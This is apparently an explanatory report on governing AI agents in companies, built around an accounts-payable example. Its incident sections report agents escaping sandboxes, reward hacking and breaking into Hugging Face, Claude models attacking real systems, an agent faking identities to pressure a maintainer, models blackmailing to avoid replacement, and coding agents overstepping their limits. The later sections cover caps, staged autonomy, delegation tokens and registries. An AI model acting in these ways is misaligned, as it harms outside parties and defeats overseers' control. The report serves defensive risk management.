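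Newer models have stopped making some of these mistakes. One incident in the collection was a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an ordinary hazard of such work, such as an amount in the wrong unit. None of the five current models repeated the mistake in the simulation, though a small older model did.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The developers' own reports describe laboratory incidents in 2026 that went further than any of these. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in July the company was testing the hacking skills of several models, chiefly one it never meant to release. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without permission to use the internet or contact one another, but they got around both restrictions. They then found login details that people had left exposed online, and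 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wang and colleagues.

The incident began when agents looked for answers to the test as a shortcut. OpenAI calls this habit reward hacking, because training had rewarded models for results obtained in unintended ways. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among them. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check their method. They spent days trying to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

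Milder shortcuts are common in tests. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had recently found cheating in every frontier model it checked for it.

Some of OpenAI's agents took the shortcut knowing it was a breach. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped over the same concern, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". None of this suggests that the agents wanted to do damage. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

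Wang and colleagues reproduced the start of this episode, without the break-in. They set 70 agents to work in separate containers and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish because another agent had their decryption key. A line in the configuration listed a shared message board, and 11 of those 35 agents used it to ask for their key. When the line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted. Another version had a rule against messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That version also contained a sentence about scoring that isn't in the original reports, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

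OpenAI had run the test with fewer safeguards than its products have. It later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A hundredfold fall from 50% would still leave break-ins in one run in 200, and the figure comes from OpenAI itself. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July. The evidence about what happened in training during May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

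### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, across three organisations. The task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner meant that Claude did have access.

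The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it didn't stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which then ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but concluded that the internet it could see was staged.
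- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as people intend. That conclusion suits the company but is largely fair, because Claude's task was to attack something and the prompt set no limits on where it could look. Most of what it did resulted from a mistake about which systems were real. Anthropic's explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well, since that model continued after identifying a real company, although in two of its runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

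Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real company when it can, because the total doesn't show how many runs put a real target within reach. Employers can learn more from the setup error, which, like the shared database at Replit, connected an agent to live systems while it did work meant for a safe copy.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

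AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models, in which AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Investigators then found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

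Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because many of the cases came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going outside its scope. Agents behaved this way in some correctly configured runs too, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, so their actions were more clearly shortcuts than breaches of a stated limit, but their attempts at concealment make the actions hard to dismiss as misunderstandings. AISI says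 it doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes a breach of instructions that OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI had told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the model found a weakness in its sandbox and submitted a code change on a public website. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, then restored limited access with new monitoring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which also involved deception. The list shows that such conduct happens, but not how often, because it doesn't count the runs without incident.

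### The blackmail experiments of 2025

Before these incidents, the best-known evidence of agents knowingly misbehaving came from simulated workplaces. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Instructions forbidding such conduct made it less frequent but did not stop it.

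Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real deployments, and that its scenarios left the models few other ways to reach their goals. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) ran the blackmail scenario on ten models to test how much this lack of alternatives mattered. The average blackmail rate fell from 38.7% to 1.2% when the model could report its concern through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The OpenAI agents that caused the most trouble were also stuck, on tasks that no model had solved. Agents may be less likely to resort to unacceptable methods if they have an acceptable way to stop or ask for help.

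In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at AISI, compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They argued that both relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human traits to their subjects. AISI's incident a year later answers part of that criticism, because its agent tried to deceive real people. But the incident involved only a small number of events, and it is still unclear how well the agent understood its situation.

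### How far the tests predict conduct at work

There are strong reasons not to apply the laboratory incidents to an office. The agents were assigned hacking tasks, the developers' filters were off, and in two of the three investigations some agents had false information about their situation. AISI says that its test conditions don't reflect how the public accesses these models, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. AISI's 10 runs in 122 therefore don't imply an 8% chance that an accounts-payable agent will invent false identities.

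The simulations by Wang and colleagues are closer to ordinary work, because most of the tasks were jobs such as repairing software or tidying a mailbox. Five current models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, and in at most 1% of sessions without the hazard. The researchers later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of the 108 simulations, and it did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the earlier five models on the same set. But the researchers built each simulation around a hazard that had already caused harm. The results therefore estimate how often an agent does harm when such a hazard is present, and a company would also need to know how many of these hazards its own systems contain.

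The best figures on ordinary use come from programmers' sessions with coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and gone beyond the request on its own initiative in 10%; an episode could fall into more than one category. Many of the constraint violations were minor, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to. The logs seldom show whether the agent knew it was breaking a constraint.

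Most episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. About 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%, or about one for every 1,870 sessions) did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. There is no evidence that the rate of hard-to-reverse damage in programming also applies to payments. If it did, and each invoice counted as a session, an agent that handled 40 invoices each working day would do such damage about every nine weeks.

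The figure is also uncertain for programming. An AI model graded the episodes, and its severity ratings agreed with human experts' ratings only 64% of the time. The developers had chosen to make their sessions public, so the data are weak evidence about private company systems. Tang and colleagues could count only the problems that somebody complained about in the conversation.

There is no comparable published rate for virtual employees that handle payments, personnel records or customer accounts. The coding figures may understate the risk from such agents, because a developer was usually present to object, whereas an accounts-payable agent working overnight has nobody to object until morning. Where the logs show how an episode ended, the agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91% of cases and without prompting in 3%. In sessions where developers tended to delegate larger tasks, 8%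 of damaging episodes affected outside systems, compared with 2% in other sessions.

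## Choosing the agent's job and who answers for it

A company can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent a smaller job, which is easiest to do before the agent has an account. Someone has to decide whether the task needs an agent, how much the agent may do alone, how large a loss the company could bear, and who will answer for the agent's conduct.

### Whether the task needs an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance tells organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping steps that add little value. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies that wrote the guidance, urged organisations in its own summary to ask whether each use really needs AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

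Much of accounts payable doesn't need an agent. Suppose the order number and amount match the company's records on 32 of the 40 daily invoices. An ordinary program could pay those and leave the other eight, worth about $8,000, for the agent to investigate. The company could also ask regular suppliers to submit invoices through a form with fixed fields, so that the agent reads fewer emails in which an outsider could hide instructions.

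The company can also divide up the remaining work. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, discusses what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The term refers to an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The accounts-payable agent meets all three conditions because it looks up suppliers' bank details, reads strangers' emails and can send messages and money.

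One proposed remedy is to never give a single agent all three abilities. The agent could read the emails and pass on only an order number and an amount, while an ordinary program looks up the bank account in the supplier register and makes the payment. Hidden text in an email could then no longer redirect the money to a new account. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such restrictions can make an agent less useful. In this case, the agent could no longer tell a supplier which bank account the company has on file.

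### The agencies' advice to keep to low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published the joint guidance on 1 May. Besides limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, the agencies, from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommend expanding their access in stages. They sort the risks into five classes:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone takes over its identity.
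- Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets the agent up. In one invented scenario, a customer support agent's permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker who breaks into a connected scheduling tool exploits those old approvals, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behaviour risks include shortcuts and misunderstandings. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart.
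- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, which can pass errors to one another. One agent may invent a fact that the next treats as true.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out what caused an action. If several agents each handle part of a payment and keep separate logs, investigators may be unable to tell which one made the mistake.

Structural and accountability risks grow as a company connects more agents, so it makes sense to start with one.

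The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't define "low-risk" or set a monetary limit. Looking up an order changes nothing, so it carries little risk by these criteria. Paying an unfamiliar bank account carries a high risk because the recipient may move the money before the company tries to recall it. Suppliers' bank details are also sensitive. On a strict reading, the agencies' advice would rule out the accounts-payable agent's current job.

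Other parts of the guidance are hard to reconcile with such a strict reading. The agencies wrote it partly for operators of critical infrastructure, where they say agents already support mission-critical work, and they give advice on handling high-impact actions, such as having a person approve them first. They also link their caution to the current state of the technology, asking organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature.

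It can also be hard to tell which actions are low-risk. In September 2026 the NCSC outlined a way to rate automated cyber-defence actions by risk and start with the safest, which often only advise a person. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, said more research was needed on how to prove that such actions are low-risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. PocketOS misjudged the risk of the token its agent found because the company thought the token could only manage web domains.

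### What the worst misuse could cost

A company can put a figure on part of the risk by multiplying the number of payments an agent can make in an hour, the largest payment it can make without approval, and the hours until somebody stops it. For the accounts-payable agent, with a $5,000 limit per payment and 24 hours to detection, that gives:

20 × $5,000 × 24 = $2.4 million

This is 60 times what the agent pays out on a normal day. A rolling 24-hour cap of $50,000 would limit the possible loss to that amount and still cover the usual $40,000 a day. The cap applies at any moment to the total paid in the previous 24 hours, so it doesn't reset at midnight. At full speed, the agent would reach it after ten payments, or about half an hour. The payments system has to enforce the cap.

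The 24-hour detection time is an assumption, and some recent incidents took much longer to surface. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about its agent's breach 84 days after it happened, though some of that time may have passed after OpenAI found the breach. Payments appear on bank statements, so an accounts department that checks its statements daily should detect a wrong payment sooner. The table shows how much the assumption matters.

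| Time until someone stops the payments | Possible loss without a cap | Possible loss with the rolling cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 24 hours | $2.4 million | $50,000 |
| 62 hours (6 p.m. Friday to 8 a.m. Monday) | $6.2 million | $150,000 |
| 72 days | $172.8 million | $3.6 million |

Most companies' accounts would be empty long before the loss reached $172.8 million. Even with the cap, whoever is misusing the agent can take another $50,000 each day the misuse goes undetected.

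The calculation also leaves out leaked data. Someone misusing the account could copy every supplier's bank details and years of email without making a payment, and a spending cap would not prevent this. The figure does not include the cost of an investigation, or of paying genuine suppliers late because fraudulent payments have used up the cap. If the company runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own cap, it could lose $500,000 a day.

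The uncapped figure could be too low, because a thief with a stolen token may send payments faster than the agent does, or too high, because the bank may recover some of the money. It is also a worst case, with no estimate of how likely it is. A company can still use the figure to decide whether it could survive the loss, or to compare two versions of the job. If the agent handled only the eight unmatched invoices, a cap of $10,000 would be enough on a normal day.

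### The case for giving agents more

Some organisations already give agents more than the low-risk work the agencies advise. Insurance companies, for example, use them to decide claims, according to the OpenID Foundation's members. The Frontier Model Forum is more open to such uses. It argues that some users are better placed to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes tasks because they are more skilled and tolerant of risk, and it asks organisations to weigh security against usability. The argument has some merit, although the Forum's members profit when companies give agents more to do. Clerks also make mistakes and fall for false invoices, so a company that keeps agents away from payments still loses money to errors and fraud.

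A company would have to compare the losses caused by agents and by clerks doing the same work to show that agents do better. Neither the Forum's brief nor the reports about insurers include such a comparison. They show that some companies will accept the risk, which is weak evidence that it is worth taking.

In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece from November 2026, Miller describes what his own company, HelmGuard, found when it began monitoring its agents. They had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but HelmGuard's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where Miller thinks nobody would have noticed them without monitoring. He has a commercial interest in the subject and doesn't say how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. His account suggests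 that technical limits can contain an agent doing consequential work, but also that a company may wrongly believe its agents are behaving well because it hasn't monitored them.

The case for wider use of agents is strongest where a company can limit the loss in advance. A profitable business might reasonably risk $50,000 to have its invoices paid faster, even though the agencies wouldn't class payments as low-risk. The agencies' advice is harder to dismiss for confidential data, because a company can't take back what has leaked. Both points favour giving an accounts payable agent a spending cap and access to as few bank details as possible.

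### How much the agent may do alone

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is mainly for organisations that expect their agents to work with significant autonomy, including some that may let agents make decisions in live systems with little or no human involvement. These organisations are likely to go further than the NCSC and the other agencies recommended in May, but the NCSC did not withdraw that recommendation.

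The NCSC wants these organisations to decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls. It warns against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards. Turner describes the recommended controls in detail in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. They include running every agent in a sandbox, giving it its own identity and short-lived credentials, monitoring it, and being able to halt it immediately.

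The advice distinguishes three levels of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a clerk approves each payment before the agent makes it. With a human on the loop, the agent pays while the clerk watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the agent pays without anyone reviewing what it does. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends keeping people involved and also using technical controls to enforce limits.

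It also wants organisations to write down what the agent's job includes and excludes, including "red lines" that the agent must never cross. The agent's instructions should explain what it is meant to achieve, which actions it may take, and when to stop and ask. The NCSC warns that an agent lacks common sense and may interpret a goal literally. A manager who writes "clear this week's invoices" should therefore add that the agent must skip disputed invoices and never pay an account missing from the supplier register. On long tasks, the organisation may have to repeat such limits so that the agent's software doesn't lose them. The NCSC advises against relying on instructions alone, however well written.

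An agent doesn't need all its autonomy on the first day. The agencies behind the May guidance recommend increasing access and independence in steps, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them or pull back. The accounts-payable agent could progress like this:

1. It reads invoices and suggests which order each one matches. A clerk makes the payments.
2. It prepares the payments, and the clerk releases each one.
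3. It pays invoices of up to $1,000 to suppliers already in the register, during office hours, while a clerk watches.
4. It pays up to $5,000 at any hour, within the $50,000 cap.

The move from office hours to nights follows the NCSC's suggestion that organisations experiment while more people are there to oversee the agent, and extend its hours once the controls have proved effective.

Neither set of advice includes a pass mark for moving to the next step, and a short trial is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the agent handles 800 invoices in 20 working days without a wrong payment. If errors are independent and equally likely on every invoice, the highest error rate *p* consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − *p*)⁸⁰⁰ = 0.05. This is about 0.37%, or about one wrong payment every seven working days. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the company would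 need about 3,000 consecutive error-free invoices, which would take 75 working days.

Even a long trial reveals little about prompt injection if no attacker emails the agent. The company can test the agent by sending it poisoned invoices, preferably while a clerk still releases every payment. It should repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model or the agent gets a new tool, because the earlier results may no longer apply. The May guidance recommends testing under such changes.

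The NCSC said that formal guidance would eventually replace its August advice, but this does not appear to have happened by late November 2026. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still called the advice interim that month. The NCSC published new advice about agents on 24 November, but it covers defending against criminals who use agents in attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

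### Who answers for the agent

In May, the NCSC told organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It also said that people remain responsible for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences, according to Security.NL's *Brits NCSC*.

The owner is the named person who answers for the agent's access and conduct. For the accounts-payable agent, this should probably be the head of accounts payable, who knows what a correct payment looks like and can change the agent's job. An engineer who set up the account may lack both that knowledge and that authority. Someone else should approve the agent's access, so that the owner can't expand it alone. At least one person who can stop the agent must be reachable whenever it runs, even overnight.

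The person who gives the agent a task answers for the request. If a manager tells it to pay every invoice by Friday "whatever it takes", the manager shares the blame for what follows. But a clerk who asks for one ordinary payment shouldn't answer for access they neither chose nor knew about.

The supplier answers for the product it sold and for any credentials it holds. If attackers steal the company's tokens from the supplier, as happened with Salesloft's Drift, the company's own staff may have done nothing wrong. The contract will largely determine how much the supplier must pay and how quickly it must report a theft, so the company should settle both before it connects the agent to its payments system.

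The employer answers to suppliers, customers and regulators for the system it chose to run. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. An unpaid supplier still has a claim against the company, even if such a policy specifies which employee must explain the wrong payment.

This gives a practical answer to Clinton's question about an agent that breaks into the company's code-testing system after running for a couple of weeks. Inside the company, the owner answers for the break-in, because they were responsible for the agent's access and for leaving it running. The person who started the task answers only for what they asked the agent to do, unless they are also the owner. If a fault in the product let the agent break in, the company may have a claim against the supplier. These responsibilities are the same however long the agent has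 run, but the owner is more likely to have lost track of an agent that has run for a long time. The NCSC recommends regularly reassessing whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk. An owner could do this by giving every long task an end date, after which the agent stops unless the owner renews the task.

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared among developers, deployers, tool providers, the outside services that agents use, and users. This fairly describes who can help prevent an incident, but it is less useful after one, when each party can blame another. A company that has named an owner for an agent at least knows who must respond first.

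### What the law says

Courts and regulators are more likely to hold the company responsible than its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts and concerned wrong information, so it is only a modest guide to a case in which an agent moves money or breaks into a system. It also leaves open how a company and its supplier should share the cost.

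Under National Law Review's rule, the employee who deployed the agent is responsible. This may work for internal discipline, but an outsider who has lost money will usually seek compensation from the employer, which can afford to pay.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent" but covers agents as AI systems. The Act sets separate duties for the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer that uses the system. A company that buys an accounts-payable agent is normally the deployer. If it builds the agent itself on another developer's model, it can be both the system's provider and its deployer.

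The legal duties depend on what the agent does. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, data protection law applies to an agent that checks invoices and triggers payments when it handles personal data about employees or suppliers. If the agent also assesses creditworthiness, it falls into the AI Act's high-risk category, which has much stricter requirements. An agent that screens job applicants is also high-risk. An employer could therefore take on new legal duties by adding one task to an existing agent's job.

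Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An employer needs much the same list to work out its exposure. They also note that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Meeting the AI Act's regulatory duties doesn't settle who bears the loss from a wrong payment.

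In October 2026 the UK government said it would look at strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with autonomous systems that evade human oversight, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. By November the Bill had a clause on agents, which Miller says would let the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" causes an incident. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. As Miller describes it, the clause doesn't decide who must compensate the victims. Reporting near misses, such as the attempt by HelmGuard's agent to fetch secrets, would remain voluntary.

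## Giving the agent an identity and credentials

The owner of the accounts-payable agent can answer for its payments only if the company can tell them apart from payments that people and other programs make. Whether it can depends on how the agent logs in.

### Four ways for an agent to log in

Suppose a clerk called Maria works alongside the agent. The company could give the agent Maria's login, let it share a service account with other programs, or create an account that only the agent uses. It could also give the agent its own identity and use delegation, so that the agent acts for Maria and the record shows both of them.

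| Arrangement | What the log shows | Whose permissions apply | What happens when Maria leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's login | Maria made the payment | Everything Maria may do | The agent stops when the company closes her account |
| Shared service account | The service account made the payment, which could mean any program that uses it | Everything the account may do, including what the other programs need | The agent keeps running, and so does any copy of the key that Maria kept |
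| The agent's own account | The agent made the payment | The agent's | The agent keeps running, but needs a new owner if Maria was its owner |
| Own identity with delegation | The agent made the payment for Maria | Only what both Maria and the agent may do, if the company sets it up that way | The agent can't get new tokens for Maria, but can still work for other clerks |

Giving the agent Maria's login is the quickest option to set up, because her account already has access to everything the agent needs. Security specialists call this impersonation, since the agent acts under a person's identity and the record shows only the person. NIST objected in its August 2026 post that sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they can't later deny it. If a payment to a fraudster goes through Maria's login, nobody can tell from the log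 whether she or the agent made it, so she can't prove her innocence if the agent did it and can blame the agent if she did it herself.

An agent with its own login can also obtain a person's login during a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, lets an agent ask its user for more information. NIST points out that an agent could use this feature to ask for a password, although the protocol includes a specific warning against requesting sensitive information this way.

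Some public bodies are also wary of borrowed logins because of how much access comes with them. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. A borrowed login would also cause trouble if Maria left, because closing her account would stop the invoice payments. A manager might be tempted to leave it open, and a former employee would then have a working login.

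A shared service account avoids tying the agent to one person, but makes its actions hard to trace. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a hurried team giving a procurement assistant an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Investigators have to piece together what happened from chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

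Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company software. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant then tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request. If such an assistant runs on a shared administrator account, the attempt may succeed, and the log will show the account but not the person who wanted access.

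Shared credentials may nevertheless be the most common arrangement. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. The rest let agents inherit people's credentials.

A separate account clearly identifies the agent's actions in the log and lets the company give the agent less access than a clerk has. The five-country guidance recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity, according to Enterprise Security Tech. But the account doesn't show who asked for a payment. All 500 employees in the example can message the agent, and the payments system would receive all their requests from the same account. With delegation, each request also carries the employee's name, so the payments system can refuse it if that employee works in marketing.

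Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, offers a rule for choosing whose identity an agent should use in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the business should act under its own identity. An agent that does a task for one person should also carry that person's identity, and do only what both the agent and the person are permitted to do. An agent that sorts every customer's support tickets therefore needs only its own identity, but one that changes computer infrastructure for an engineer usually needs the engineer's as well.

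By this rule, the accounts-payable agent needs both arrangements, because it works for the business when it goes through the morning's invoices and for Maria when she asks it to pay a particular supplier. The company shouldn't attach Maria's name to the morning's invoices just to make the log look complete, because the log would then show her authorising payments she had never seen.

### Delegation step by step

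Companies can set up delegation with OAuth, the standard behind the tokens that an attacker stole from Drift. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension that lets a program swap the tokens it holds for a new one. The extension, which engineers call RFC 8693, dates from January 2020 and covers both impersonation and delegation. If Maria asks the agent at 10 a.m. to pay one supplier, the exchange could go as follows:

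1. Maria logs in, and the company's identity system issues a token that represents her. This is the subject token.
2. The agent's software proves its own identity and receives a token that represents the agent. This is the actor token.
3. The software sends both tokens to the identity system and asks for a new one that it can use to make payments.
4. The identity system checks that both tokens are genuine and that the agent may act for Maria. Her token can include a field that lists who may do so.
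5. The identity system issues a new token that contains both names and expires at 10:15.
6. The software attaches this token to its payment request. The payments system checks the token, makes the payment and records both names.

A simplified version of the new token looks like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-payable-agent" },
  "aud": "payments-system",
  "scope": "make-payment",
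  "exp": 1796033700
}
```

A real token also identifies the system that issued it and carries a digital signature, which lets the payments system confirm that nobody has altered the contents. The payments system can then use each field for a different check:

- The subject ("sub") is Maria, whose authority the agent is using. The payments system can check that she is one of the three clerks who may make payments.
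- The actor ("act") is the agent. The payments system can check that this agent may make payments, apply the agent's own limit and record its name.
- The audience ("aud") is the system that should accept the token. The payments system would reject a token for the supplier register, so a thief who stole one from the register couldn't use it to move money.
- The scope is the action that the token permits. The payments system would refuse if the agent used this token to change a spending limit.
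- The expiry ("exp") is the time after which the payments system must reject the token. Computers often count time in seconds from the start of 1970, and this number means 10:15 a.m. in London on 30 November 2026.

When the token names both Maria and the agent, the company can apply the stricter of their two limits. If Maria may pay up to $10,000 and the agent up to $5,000, the agent can't pay more than $5,000 on her behalf. Token exchange supplies the names but doesn't determine which limit applies, so somebody has to write that rule.

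None of the five fields identifies an invoice, an amount or a bank account. If hidden text in an email hijacked the agent at 10:05, the agent could use the token to pay an outsider, and the log would show that it had acted for Maria. A delegated log entry is therefore evidence of whose authority the agent used, but it doesn't show that the person approved the payment.

A company that believes it has set up delegation may have set up impersonation. Descope, which sells login software, explains that a request with only a subject token produces impersonation, because it gives the identity system no actor to include. Impersonation can also result when the program does send an actor token. In an example from Token Protocol Explorer, an unofficial guide, the identity system still returns a token without the actor field, which looks just like one the person obtained herself. An auditor should therefore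 open an issued token and look for the actor field.

The payments system also has to use that field. If it reads only the subject field, it will record Maria alone, even though the token is correct. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, that existing specifications represent the actor inconsistently, so companies have to rely on vendors' own conventions. McGuinness proposes a common format that keeps the person who gave the authority separate from the agent using it and from the application's registration with the identity system.

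### Proving which program is running

Before the agent's software can get a token, it has to prove that it is the accounts-payable agent. It could use a secret key stored in a file, but anyone who copied the file could pose as the agent. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) removes the need for such a file by giving a workload, or running program, an identity based on what the program is and where it runs.

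SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, could do this for the accounts-payable agent. An administrator first registers the agent, specifying which machine and container (a packaged copy of the software) it should run in. When the agent's software starts, it requests an identity from SPIRE without presenting a password or key. SPIRE gets information about the software from the machine's operating system and compares it with the registration. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate in the agent's name, which the software can use to log in.

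A thief who copied the agent's program to a laptop couldn't get a certificate, because the laptop wouldn't match the registration. An intruder who took control of the genuine program could still get one. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and a related standard for programs that run across several systems as the most mature way to authenticate agents. NIST's concept paper also lists SPIFFE as an option.

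The certificate doesn't show what the program will do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container but not the model. If the agent's software sends each invoice to a model on a supplier's servers, the supplier could replace that model and SPIRE would still issue the same certificate. SPIFFE can't detect a poisoned invoice either, because the email carrying it doesn't change the program.

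### A registry of agents

A company that gives each agent its own identity needs to keep a list of its agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. At that ratio, the example company with 500 employees would have 72,000 non-human identities, too many for anyone to remember which ones belong to agents.

The registry should list each agent's purpose, its owner, the person who approved its access, the systems it uses, and the model and supplier behind it. It should also record the type of credential and its expiry date, but not the credential itself, because a thief who copied the registry could then use every agent's access. Bradshaw's procurement assistant had no named sponsor, so when its orders went wrong, nobody was responsible for explaining why it had its permissions.

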